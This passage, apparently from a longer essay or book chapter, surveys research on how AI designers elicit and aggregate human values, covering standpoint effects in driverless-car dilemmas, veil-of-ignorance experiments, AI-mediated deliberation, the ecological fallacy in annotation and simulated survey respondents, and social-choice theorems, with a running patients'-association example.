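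Gill (2021), in *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed 1,006 Americans and 672 students. They considered the choice between protecting the passenger and protecting a pedestrian more important than any of the technical, legal or other ethical challenges he listed. Some researchers dismiss such dilemmas as too contrived and too rare to matter for car design. Gill's finding doesn't address how rare they are, but it suggests that people take the question seriously when they answer it. However, Gill treats potential buyers as the most critical stakeholders, which is itself a choice of standpoint, since pedestrians who will never ride in these cars have as much at stake.

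### The same question from three positions

Bonnefon and colleagues changed the wording and the standpoint together, so their surveys can't show which change mattered. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, kept the wording constant. They randomly assigned each participant to imagine being a passenger, a pedestrian or an uninvolved observer, and asked everyone how the car should act "in your opinion". Participants saw sketches of crashes in which the car could save either one passenger or a group of one, two, five or ten pedestrians, and had 15 seconds to decide on each. Mayer and colleagues ran the experiment with 325 people, mostly students, and again with 365 older adults from an online panel. In two further experiments, with 312 and 388 people, they reversed the numbers, so that the choice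 was between one pedestrian and up to ten passengers.

The table shows how much the answers of people cast as passengers differed from those of people cast as pedestrians, measured by Cohen's w, which is 0 when two groups answer alike. Mayer and colleagues calculated w over all the answers in each experiment. This makes every figure look small, so the figures are more useful compared with one another than on their own.

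| Lives at stake | One passenger, students | One passenger, panel | One pedestrian, students | One pedestrian, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1 against 2 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1 against 5 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 1 against 10 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

All sixteen gaps are statistically significant, and in each, pedestrians were more willing than passengers to sacrifice the passenger. Among the students, the gap shrank as more lives were at stake. In the panel it hardly changed, even though both passengers and pedestrians moved towards saving the larger number. Using a word like "should" in the question therefore isn't enough to produce an impartial answer, because people still answer from their own position.

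Participants in different positions still agreed in some cases. When two or more pedestrians were in danger, most participants wanted the car to sacrifice its single passenger, including most of those who imagined being that passenger. Observers tended to side with the larger group. Their answers were statistically indistinguishable from those of pedestrians when the car could save five or ten people on the road and, in the panel, from those of passengers when it could save two or more people inside.

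Mayer and colleagues tested whether participants said they would die for others because it sounded good. They asked 1,380 people to imagine being a pedestrian whose survival would require a car to kill its five passengers. One group was asked directly whether the car should kill the passengers to save the pedestrian, and 41.0% said it should. The others saw that statement next to one about their birth month, and reported only whether they agreed with exactly one of the two. This concealed each person's view, but the researchers knew how common each birth month is and could estimate the overall share who agreed, which was 40.1%. The same method has detected exaggeration elsewhere. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, 94.5% of people asked directly claimed to wash their hands properly, compared with an estimated 78.1% when asked indirectly. Participants' willingness to be sacrificed therefore seems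 to have been sincere, at least as an opinion about a hypothetical scenario.

### Whether the gap comes from showing one side

In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, a commentary with the same title as the original survey paper, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017) argue that Bonnefon and colleagues partly created the conflict they reported. The survey scenarios asked respondents to imagine being in the car but never to imagine being a pedestrian. Car buyers are also pedestrians, and if respondents had thought about both positions, they might have wanted to buy the car they considered moral. Martin and colleagues propose asking people how willing they would be to buy each kind of car and how willing they would be for others to buy it.

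Bonnefon and colleagues had already asked nearly the same thing as the second question in their fourth survey, and found the gap there too. The point about the missing pedestrian is harder to answer. In a later review, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, report that when they showed people the positions of both passenger and pedestrian and told them they were equally likely to occupy either, the conflict between moral judgement and purchase disappeared, and both moved towards saving more lives. The team is summarising its own experiments in support of its own theory, so an independent replication would be valuable. If the result holds up, the personal answers in the original surveys reflect what people want as passengers, rather than what they want given that they are sometimes pedestrians too.

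The review also criticises an earlier experiment in which Huang and colleagues told participants that they were equally likely to be any of ten people, nine of them on the road. Swerving then cuts a participant's chance of dying from nine in ten to one in ten, so even a perfectly selfish person would choose it. Martin and colleagues' version is also impartial in a sense, but it makes her equally likely to be on either side, however many people are there. Her chance of dying is then one half whichever way the car goes, so selfishness gives her no reason to prefer either. A designer who copied this version for the patients' association would ask members to imagine a 50% chance of losing from the release, when only 40 out of 100 of them would lose.

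### Choosing before knowing one's position

Huang's experiment is a version of the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. Gabriel explored this as one of the procedures for AI, and later helped to test it. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, recruited 2,508 people for five studies of a game about harvesting trees. Each participant belonged to a group of four whose fields ranged from sparse to dense, and an AI assistant could help to harvest. The participant chose whether the assistant would follow a principle of helping the worst-off players or one of collecting as many trees as possible, which meant helping those already doing well. Some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose, and others found out afterwards.

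Participants behind the veil were more likely to choose the principle of helping the worst off. In the first study, their odds of choosing it were 9.3 times those of participants who knew their field, but with only 239 people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 37.6. Two larger studies, with about 890 people each, gave more reliable estimates of 2.6 and 2.2. The effect persisted in a fourth study, where participants knew that the other three players were computer programs. It was no longer detectable in a fifth, where Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed the results only as bar charts. The effect seems to depend on describing the principles in words, so two designers who both hide people's positions could still get different answers by labelling the options differently.

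Weidinger and colleagues then gave participants a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. They were most interested in people whose principle had helped them before but would not help them in the new field. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst off from behind the veil stood by that choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest, the figures were 29% and 33%. The veil therefore made only the choice to help the worst off more durable. This second round was hypothetical, with no money at stake.

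Fairness seems to explain people's choices behind the veil better than caution does. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choices accounted for 51.2% of the variation in those choices, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. But people gave their reasons after choosing, and some may have come up with them only then. The studies also offered only two principles. In earlier experiments by Frohlich and colleagues, people liked mixtures that guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximise the total, but Weidinger and colleagues' participants didn't have that option.

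Under the veil, the patients' association would ask its members about the release before they knew who would gain and who would lose. Each would face a 60% chance of gaining 1 unit and a 40% chance of losing 2, an expected loss of 0.2. Both a member who considered only her own prospects and one who cared most about the worst off would then have reason to refuse, although 60 of the 100 will want to share once they know their position. However, a member whose employer once learned of her diagnosis knows something about privacy that the others don't, and the association loses that knowledge if she has to set her own history aside.

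### What deliberation does to the answer

Even when everyone answers the collective question from the start, discussion can change their answers. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, studied this with the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups, usually of five, considered British policy questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person had five minutes to write an opinion in private. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. Members then ranked the most promising drafts, criticised the winner in writing, and ranked revised statements. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

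Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were fellow participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, and they didn't get a round of critiques, so the result is weak evidence of how the system compares with a professional. The change in people's opinions is more relevant here. In the first main set of groups, the share in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change in a comparison set of 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, so exposure to other views alone doesn't explain the shift. On two thirds of the questions, participants said that the group's final statement expressed their current view better than what they had originally written.

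Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all 5,734 participants as representative, but most of the others came from an online recruitment platform. Over three weekly sessions, support among the 200 for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. Participants heard no expert testimony, so the changes came from their own arguments and the machine's summaries of them.

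These figures show how a group can seem to conflict with its members when it doesn't. A designer who took the assembly's 75% as the group's value and the earlier 60% as the individuals' would find a 15-point disagreement, although the same people gave both answers.

Researchers disagree about whether the later answer is better. Tessler and colleagues checked whether the machine just favoured the majority. In the first statements, the minority's opinions had a weight of 0.29, exactly its average share of the group, and after the critiques that weight rose to 0.36. Even so, people's views moved towards the majority somewhat more often than towards the minority. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues that a good average isn't enough, and that a minority needs a guarantee of influence in every deliberation. This seems right, because a minority whose view is left out of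 its own group's statement gains nothing from the extra weight that minorities received in other groups.

Other critics object to designing a system to maximise agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that such a system may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, because Habermas didn't think discussion should steer towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement as a fair record of where they still disagree. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that developers could prompt the same machine to bring out disagreement instead. They would then get a different "group value" from the same opinions, which is a reason to publish the instructions with the statement.

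The machine also predicts members' preferences before they vote. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* points out that language models may predict less accurately for people who don't write in standard English or who struggle to put their views into words. These people still rank the final few statements themselves, but the drafts they would have liked may all have been dropped by then. Others may never take part. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, another study found that people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. A group value produced this way leaves out some of the people most likely to disagree with it.

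### Considered group values and quick individual clicks

Apart from the difference in standpoint, groups often settle their values through meetings, drafts and votes, whereas designers usually collect individual values quickly and from one person at a time. The patients' association may have debated its charter for a year, while its members gave their own preferences by tapping through a consent screen on their phones. The members' answers may differ from the charter because they had no time to think, rather than because they hold values that the association ignores.

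The driverless-car research has a real example. An ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry concluded that cars must never sacrifice people who don't create the risk, such as pedestrians, to save those who do, such as passengers. Mayer and colleagues observe that lay people are less strict: as the number of passengers grew, even participants cast as pedestrians became more willing to be sacrificed. But the commission was drafting official guidelines, and the participants had 15 seconds. Nobody can say how much of the difference is due to values without giving lay people the commission's arguments and time to consider them.

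In RLHF, annotators choose between two answers. As *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* argues, this gives them no way to separate their personal preference from their view of a public good. The choice doesn't record their reasons either, so a developer can't separate the two afterwards.

Open questions are better, but they can also mix the standpoints. The same paper analyses 1,500 replies from PRISM, a survey of people in 75 countries. Participants were asked to imagine instructing an AI model and to describe the traits it "should consistently exhibit", which sounds like a rule for everyone. They were also invited to name content they "don't want to see", which sounds like a request for themselves. The median participant finished the whole survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes, or about 40 seconds per question, so the paper treats the replies as "top of mind" preferences. Yet many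 people distinguished, without being asked to, between what a model should do by default, which is close to a collective answer, and what it should do if a user requests it, which leaves room for personal ones.

Public consultations could ask directly about both personal and collective standpoints, but there are few to learn from. Constitutional AI is a method in which developers train a model to follow a written list of principles. The only participatory version that *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found, as of 2026, included only US citizens, so any question about what "we" want could only refer to Americans. The usual principles have the model guess at other people's values, for example by telling it to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as harmful or offensive to a non-western audience". Nobody in that audience has given a personal or a collective answer. The Global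 AI Dialogues, which covered education, public services and culture, did ask people in several countries. Participants agreed that AI in education should be accessible, but Nigerians took this to mean good output, while Germans and Japanese took it to mean personalisation. An agreed group value can conceal differences that a follow-up question to each person would reveal.

### A matched design

A fair comparison would ask the same people both questions, about the same decision, before and after the same discussion. In the patients' association, every member would say whether she wants her own records in this particular release, and whether the association should include members' records in it. The designer would randomise the order of the two questions, since answering one may influence the other. Suppose the number of members out of 100 who say yes is as follows:

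| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| My own records | 60 | 65 |
| All members' records | 70 | 80 |

The same 100 people produced both the 80 for the debated charter and the 60 for the consent screen. A designer who saw only those two numbers would wrongly conclude that the association is much keener on sharing than its members are. There is no single way to divide the gap of 20 between the question and the discussion, because changing the question raises support by 10 members before the discussion and by 15 after it, perhaps because the discussion dwelt on the common good. The designer should therefore report all four numbers.

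The experiments suggest some refinements. Answers can change just because people have had longer to think, so a random half of the members should answer twice with no discussion in between. Everyone should read about both a patient who gains from the release and a patient who loses, which meets Martin and colleagues' objection. If members don't yet know whether they will gain or lose, the designer can record their choice and ask again once they find out, as Weidinger and colleagues did. If the discussion leads to a written statement, each member should say whether she accepts it for herself as well as for the association.

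Deliberation is too slow and expensive for the many thousands of comparisons used to train a reward model. But a developer can ask a random sample of annotators which of two answers they would want to receive, and which one the model should give to anyone who makes that request. One question is enough where the two choices usually match, but where they often differ, as they might on medical or political topics, the developer has to decide which question to use for training before collecting more data. An association that can't afford to have all its members deliberate can leave its charter out of the comparison and check members' quick answers about their own records against an equally quick vote on the policy.

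## What group averages reveal about the people in the group

A designer who asks everyone the same question from the same standpoint may still learn only each group's average answer. For example, a developer might know from a survey that older patients care more about privacy than younger ones, and set an assistant's privacy controls by each user's age. This risks the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring something about individuals from figures that describe only their group. Social scientists usually trace the warning against this mistake to a 1950 paper by the sociologist William Robinson.

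### Different averages, similar people

Suppose a hospital asks 100 younger and 100 older patients to rate, from 1 to 5, how important it is to keep medical records private. The table shows how many patients gave each rating.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 3.00 |
| Older patients | 5 | 15 | 35 | 30 | 15 | 3.35 |

Older patients care more about privacy on average, but 85 of them could each be paired with a younger patient who gave the same rating. If the hospital picks one patient from each group at random, the older one gives the higher rating less than half the time (46.5%). The two give the same rating 25% of the time, and the older one gives the lower rating 28.5% of the time.

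Statisticians describe this with the share of variation between groups. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and for all 200 ratings it is 1.19. Each group's average is 0.175 from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.175 squared, or about 0.03. Age therefore accounts for about 2.6% of the variation, and the other 97.4% is among patients in the same age group.

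Differences between groups in people's values for AI can be small compared with the spread within groups. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) reports an early survey of 743 people chosen to resemble the US population, 755 online crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners. Respondents picked the five most important of 12 values, rated values in scenarios such as a bank screening loan applicants, and chose between values that conflicted. In the public sample, 76% put safety in their top five. Practitioners chose safety less often and fairness more often, and they rated most values as less important.

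Practitioners and the public differed most on the importance of accountability. After adjusting for scenario, gender, politics and other factors, practitioners rated it 0.10 lower, but the typical spread in ratings that these factors didn't explain was 0.24. If the ratings followed bell curves, two groups this far apart would overlap by about 83%, though this estimate is rough because most ratings were near the top of the scale. All the factors together, including the scenario, explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in ratings of importance and 3% to 8% of the variation in choices between conflicting values.

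A designer who guessed people's values from their backgrounds would also have made mistakes. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who had suffered discrimination were no more likely than anyone else to put fairness ahead of a system's performance, although they did more often put it ahead of privacy. Political leaning was a better guide, since liberal respondents more often preferred fairness in both cases.

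The survey's main conclusion is that practitioners as a group have different priorities from the public, and small average differences are enough to support it. If practitioners write a company's list of principles, a modest average difference can change which values make the list, even though most practitioners resemble many members of the public. But most of the practitioners surveyed answered an open call on Twitter, so the survey gives only a rough idea of the profession as a whole.

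### Why surveys describe countries and people separately

Averages can also mislead about which values go together. For example, three people in each of three countries might rate the importance of tradition and then of ambition.

| | First person | Second person | Third person | Country average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Country B | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |
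| Country C | 3, 5 | 4, 4 | 5, 3 | 4, 4 |

In countries where people value tradition more on average, they also value ambition more, and the correlation between the country averages is +1. Within every country, however, people who value tradition more value ambition less, and the correlation is −1. Across all nine people, it is 0. All three correlations are correct, but they measure different relationships.

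Researchers on values use different dimensions for cultures and for individuals because two values that oppose each other in one person's life may still rise and fall together across countries. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede derived his dimensions of national culture, such as individualism, from country averages, so a country's score describes the country and can't be used to measure its citizens' personalities. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values for comparing individuals and a separate set of orientations for comparing cultures.

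AI researchers can easily confuse the two levels. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that represents a population should reproduce the correlations between its opinions as well as its answers to each question. They compared two ways of making a model answer like a particular group. Training the model on the group's online posts matched the answers to single questions better, while telling it which group to imitate matched the correlations slightly better. Neither method came close to the human correlations. The test is useful, but Williams and colleagues motivate it with an example about individual respondents, who value both family and authority, and then calculate the correlations from the average answers of ten groups. As the nine people above show, a model could pass that test and still get the pattern within every group backwards.

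Ratings may not mean the same thing in every country. In the example, people in Country C may give high ratings out of habit rather than because they care more about either value. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in each group. Researchers check this in stages. First, the same questions must belong together in each group. Next, an equal increase in how strongly people hold a value must raise their answers by the same amount in each group, which makes it fair to compare how values relate to one another. Comparing averages also requires that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same rating in every group. If one country's custom adds half a point to every answer, its average will be half a point higher than that of a country whose people care just as much.

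The World Values Survey, which AI researchers often use as a benchmark, may fail these checks. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reviews the debate and cites a warning by Alemán and Woods that the survey's value scores are not comparable outside advanced post-industrial democracies. It also cites studies which found that the European Social Survey's short questionnaire, based on Schwartz's theory, does better and passes the second stage. That supports comparing how values relate to one another across European countries, but isn't enough on its own to rank those countries by their averages.

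Researchers also disagree about how much of the variation in values lies between countries. According to Wightman and colleagues, Fischer and Schwartz argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues argue that nations are powerful cultural units with more influence than the demographic differences within them. The answer depends partly on what a survey asks, because responses to practical political questions may reflect a country's current politics and media more than responses to questions about abstract values do.

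### Country and social position in Europe

Wightman and colleagues tested how much is lost when AI researchers compare models only with whole countries. They put questions from the European Social Survey to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. For each question, a person's alignment with a model is

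alignment = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

A person's alignment with a model is their average score over all the questions that every model answered. If a question has five options and the model answers 3, a person who answers 4 scores 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. People who answer 1 and 5 both score 0.6, so two people can be equally aligned with the model and still disagree completely with each other.

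The formula also gives higher scores to models that answer near the middle of the scale, since the midpoint is never far from anyone's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which tended to answer there, had the two highest average scores, 0.745 and 0.708. The lowest was 0.581. These averages are therefore weak evidence of which model shares people's values, and the differences between groups are more informative.

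The models agreed more with people who had more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs. Agreement scores differed by 0.039 between the people most and least comfortable with their household income. Religion made the largest difference of any social factor, with Protestants scoring 0.051 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, the lowest-scoring groups. The gap between women and men was only 0.01. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria, the highest- and lowest-scoring countries, was 0.09. A developer who looked only at national averages would see this gap between countries but miss the gaps between social groups.

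For most models, country alone explained 15% to 22% of the variation in people's alignment scores, about as much as all 15 social factors combined. Country and the social factors together explained considerably more, up to 43% for one model. These percentages don't resolve the debate about values, because the scores measure how close a person's answers are to a model's. Each score is also an average over dozens of questions, which cancels out some of the quirks in a person's answers, so country would usually explain less of the variation in answers to a single question. When Wightman and colleagues used only the 21 questions based on Schwartz's theory, the share explained by country shrank for most models.

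### Predicting one person from a group label

Researchers can directly test whether group labels help with individuals by trying to predict how a particular annotator will rate a particular text. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used 5,002 Americans' 111,780 ratings of whether online comments were toxic. Their basic model learned each annotator's habits separately. They then added a component shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation, and compared it with a component shared by random groups of the same sizes.

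The model predicted women's ratings no more accurately with real gender groups than with random ones. On a scale where 100 is perfect, its accuracy score was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random groups. The model already had each woman's ratings of other comments, and her gender may add little to that information. The result therefore doesn't show that gender is irrelevant to how people rate comments.

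A later study, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), tested whether demographic details help a model predict ratings by people who weren't in its training data. It combined 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators, who had judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive texts were. Training a model on annotators' age, gender, race and education improved its predictions for annotators in the training data, although giving it each person's identification number helped far more. For new annotators, the demographic details barely improved predictions over using the text alone.

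Orlikowski and colleagues explain the discrepancy by showing that demographic details helped mainly with annotators whose combination of details was unique. If a dataset has only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her, so the model learns how she rates texts rather than how Hispanic women in their forties rate them.

*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that richer combinations of attributes contribute substantially to explaining annotators' ratings, while single attributes do not. This is plausible, since being a man may mean something different depending on a person's education. But richer combinations also single people out more often, so a model may be learning about individuals rather than the group. The right test is to use new annotators, because a model that still predicts better for people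 it has never seen must have learned something about the group.

Group information can be nearly useless for one person and still improve predictions for many. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, explain why by dividing each rating of a text into three parts:

rating = general view of the text + shift typical of the person's background + everything else about the person

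Suppose a background shifts ratings by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the remaining differences among people with that background have a variance of 0.2. A model that ignores the shift adds 0.1² = 0.01 to its squared error. For one person, the remaining differences add 0.2, which is twenty times as much, so the benefit of correcting for background is hard to notice. For the average of 100 people with that background, they add only 0.2/100 = 0.002, so the 0.01 is five times as large and easier to notice. This assumes that the remaining differences are independent. If the 100 people also had the same employer, its influence on them would not average out.

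In the three datasets that Wang and colleagues used, no single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in ratings of the same text. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. When the researchers trained models to reason about annotators' backgrounds, accuracy for individuals fell slightly, from 58.3% to 56.5%, but the average squared error for whole populations also fell, from 0.120 to 0.075. A company that wanted to forecast public reaction would therefore have reason to keep the method despite its lower accuracy for individuals.

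### Describing people by their values

If age and gender reveal little about someone's values, a designer can try to describe the values directly. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. A second model used only this value profile to predict the person's other ratings. On the four largest datasets, the profiles kept over 70% of the useful information in the original ratings. The person could also read and correct their profile. The profiles predicted ratings better than demographics did in four of the five datasets that included demographic information. The exception was a survey of Americans' opinions, where political affiliation was a strong predictor. A group label can therefore work well when it is closely related to the values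 in question.

Profiles can also define new groups. Sorensen and colleagues sorted people into clusters that each shared one profile, and the clusters predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. For conversations rated for safety, two clusters kept 60% of the useful information, and eight did about as well as giving everyone a separate profile. A few clusters worked less well for a dataset covering thousands of different moral values.

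Clusters reduce the risk of the ecological fallacy because they group people who are similar. As a source of group values, however, they are limited because the members may never have met and have not agreed on anything together. Clustering also requires ratings from each person, and a profile that a system infers without asking may reveal more than the person wanted to share.

### Simulated people exaggerate group differences

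Instead of surveying people, some companies ask a language model to answer as, say, a conservative 50-year-old woman. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested this with two Claude and two Llama models on 10 questions about social attitudes in the United States and 16 about values in 63 countries. They compared the models with simple predictors built from half of the real respondents. The most important predictor was a lookup table that gives the most common answer among respondents with the same demographic details.

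On the American questions, the lookup table predicted 58.9% of individuals' answers. The best language model only matched it, while logistic regression, a standard statistical model, reached 62.2%. On the international questions, the lookup table was right 38.8% of the time and the language models between 17.0% and 27.7%. Giving partial credit for near misses didn't change the conclusion. Even the lookup table got most answers to the international questions wrong, which shows that these labels reveal little about a person, however well they are used.

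The same models matched groups much better, especially when Chen and colleagues asked for the probability of each answer. They measured the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of proportions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. When the models gave probabilities, the divergence was between 0.011 and 0.023 on the American questions. On the international questions it was between 0.037 and 0.046, excluding the smallest model, which mostly failed to give a usable answer. The divergence was several times higher when the models gave single answers.

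A model can match a population and still give individuals the wrong answer, as with the car-free streets. It can also be right about most individuals but misrepresent the population. If 70% of people support a policy, a model that always answers "yes" is right about 70% of individuals, but its simulated population is unanimous. Answering "yes" at random 70% of the time would make the simulated population match the real one, but lower the accuracy for individuals to 58%. Wang, Wang and colleagues found a similar conflict across four tasks and eleven models in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026). Adding details about each person could make predictions for individuals more accurate but the simulated population less realistic. Simulating more people made the results steadier, but didn't remove a systematic bias.

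A model can match a population's overall proportions and still exaggerate the differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but Chen and colleagues found that they explained up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, the figure was about 10% for real Americans and 60% to 69% for the models. The researchers suggest that the models give each person the stereotyped answer for their profile. If every conservative gets the typical conservative answer, no variation is left among conservatives. The models exaggerated group differences whether they gave single answers or probabilities, and the more capable Claude model did so more than the smaller one. A designer who relies on such simulations would commit the ecological fallacy using inflated group differences.

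### Reading a group's commitments from individual answers

The opposite error is to infer facts about a group from facts about its members, which sociologists call the atomistic or individualistic fallacy. Even if 90 members of the patients' association would gladly talk to researchers, the association hasn't promised researchers anything. A group can also make a commitment that most of its members would not have chosen, as the panel of Ana, Ben and Carla did when it voted on its reasons. An assistant that has to say what the association permits should therefore consult its charter and decisions, even if it has a perfect survey of the members.

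Facts about individuals can also fail to explain differences between groups that have made no commitments. Wightman and colleagues reweighted their respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and other personal characteristics, and the gaps between countries hardly changed. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.032 to 0.029. The remaining gaps may come from laws, history and public debate, or from personal characteristics that the survey didn't record.

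### What designers can use group data for

Group figures are the right evidence for questions about groups, such as whether a system ignores some of the people it serves. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 90% of users. It could satisfy 92% of a majority that makes up 95% of users, but only 52% of the minority. Diaz and Madaio (2024) argue in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* that a single measure of performance can hide such failures, and that communities may also disagree about what counts as good performance. Detecting the pattern requires an average over many users, since one dissatisfied user can't reveal it. Wightman and colleagues used averages to find that models agree least with Muslims among the social groups they examined. This is a reason to ask Muslim users what is missing, but not to give every Muslim user answers written for a typical Muslim.

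Group data can also help a designer decide whom to consult. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* describes Jury Learning, a method by Gordon and colleagues in which a developer chooses the demographic make-up of a simulated jury and a model predicts each juror's verdict. This makes explicit whose views count, but the predictions for individual jurors have all the weaknesses described above.

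A group average can provide a first guess about a new user, as long as the system lets better evidence replace it. In the hospital survey, 45% of older patients and 30% of younger ones rated privacy 4 or 5. Suppose the assistant asks patients whether it should seek permission before each use of a record, and 80% of those who rate privacy that highly say yes, compared with 20% of the others. If a patient says yes, the chance that she rates privacy 4 or 5 is 77% if she is older and 63% if she is younger. If she says no, the chance is 17% if she is older and 10% if she is younger. Her answer changes the estimate far more than her age does, so the assistant should ask.

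## Putting different people's values on one scale

A designer who gets honest answers from every member still needs a way to compare one member's answer with another's. In the patients' association, the gains of 1 unit for 60 members and the losses of 2 units for the other 40 are comparable only by assumption, and the verdict on sharing depends on that assumption.

### Rankings and strengths of preference

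Ordinal information gives the order of a member's preferences, such as preferring sharing to not sharing. Cardinal information also gives the size of the differences. If the association only asks its members which option they prefer, it learns that 60 favour sharing and 40 oppose it. It would get the same answers if each opponent stood to lose half a unit instead of 2, but the total would then be 60 − 20 = +40 rather than −20. No calculation that uses only rankings can therefore distinguish the two cases.

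Economists usually get cardinal information from one person's choices between gambles, a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a rigorous basis in the 1940s. Suppose the association could also release anonymous summaries, and a member ranks this between releasing nothing and releasing everything. She says she would be equally happy with the summaries for certain or a gamble with a 70% chance of full release and a 30% chance of none. On her scale, the summaries are then 70% of the way from no release to full release.

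The resulting scale, called a utility scale, works like a temperature scale. If one rise in temperature is larger than another in Celsius, it is also larger in Fahrenheit, but each scale has its own zero and unit. Each member's utility scale also has its own zero and unit, and nothing in her choices links them to anyone else's. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* points out that choices are not enough to determine how strongly one person prefers something compared with another person. Linking the scales requires interpersonal comparability, the assumption that one person's gain or loss can be measured against another's.

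### Arrow's theorem and Sen's way out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that rankings are too little to go on whenever there are three or more options. He asked for a rule that turns members' rankings into a consistent group ranking and meets four conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings the members have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two.
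- No single member's preferences always prevail.

No rule meets all four. Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle in which every option loses to another. Suppose 35 members prefer the full release to summaries, and summaries to releasing nothing. Another 33 prefer summaries, then releasing nothing, then the full release. The last 32 think summaries are pointless, so they prefer releasing nothing, then the full release, then summaries. The full release beats summaries by 67 votes to 33, summaries beat releasing nothing by 68 to 32, and releasing nothing beats the full release by 65 to 35.

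Majority voting meets Arrow's conditions when there are only two options, as in the original case, but it ignores how much each member stands to gain or lose.

Amartya Sen, another economist, traced the difficulty to a rule's informational basis, meaning the information the rule is allowed to use. Sen showed in 1970 that cardinal information alone doesn't help, because Arrow's conclusion still holds if each member's utilities are on a private scale. The way out is to make the information comparable between people. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, distinguishes comparisons of levels, such as who is worse off, from comparisons of units, such as who gains more. The two kinds of comparison allow different rules:

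| What the designer knows | What she can compare between members | A rule this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings only | Nothing | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Utilities on private scales | Nothing | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Rankings, with comparable levels | Who is worse off | Help whoever is worst off |
| Utilities, with a common unit | Who gains or loses more | Choose the largest total |

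The figures in the patients' case are gains and losses in a common unit, so a designer can add them up. But she can't use them to tell who is worst off. The 40 opponents lose the most from sharing, yet the 60 supporters may be so ill that they would be worse off than the opponents with or without sharing.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

John Harsanyi, also an economist, proved in 1955 that under certain conditions, the value of an option to society must equal a constant plus a weighted sum of the members' utilities. He assumed that each member's preferences between gambles are coherent enough to yield a utility scale, that society's preferences are equally coherent, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Yang and colleagues used a weighted sum of this kind for a shared assistant.

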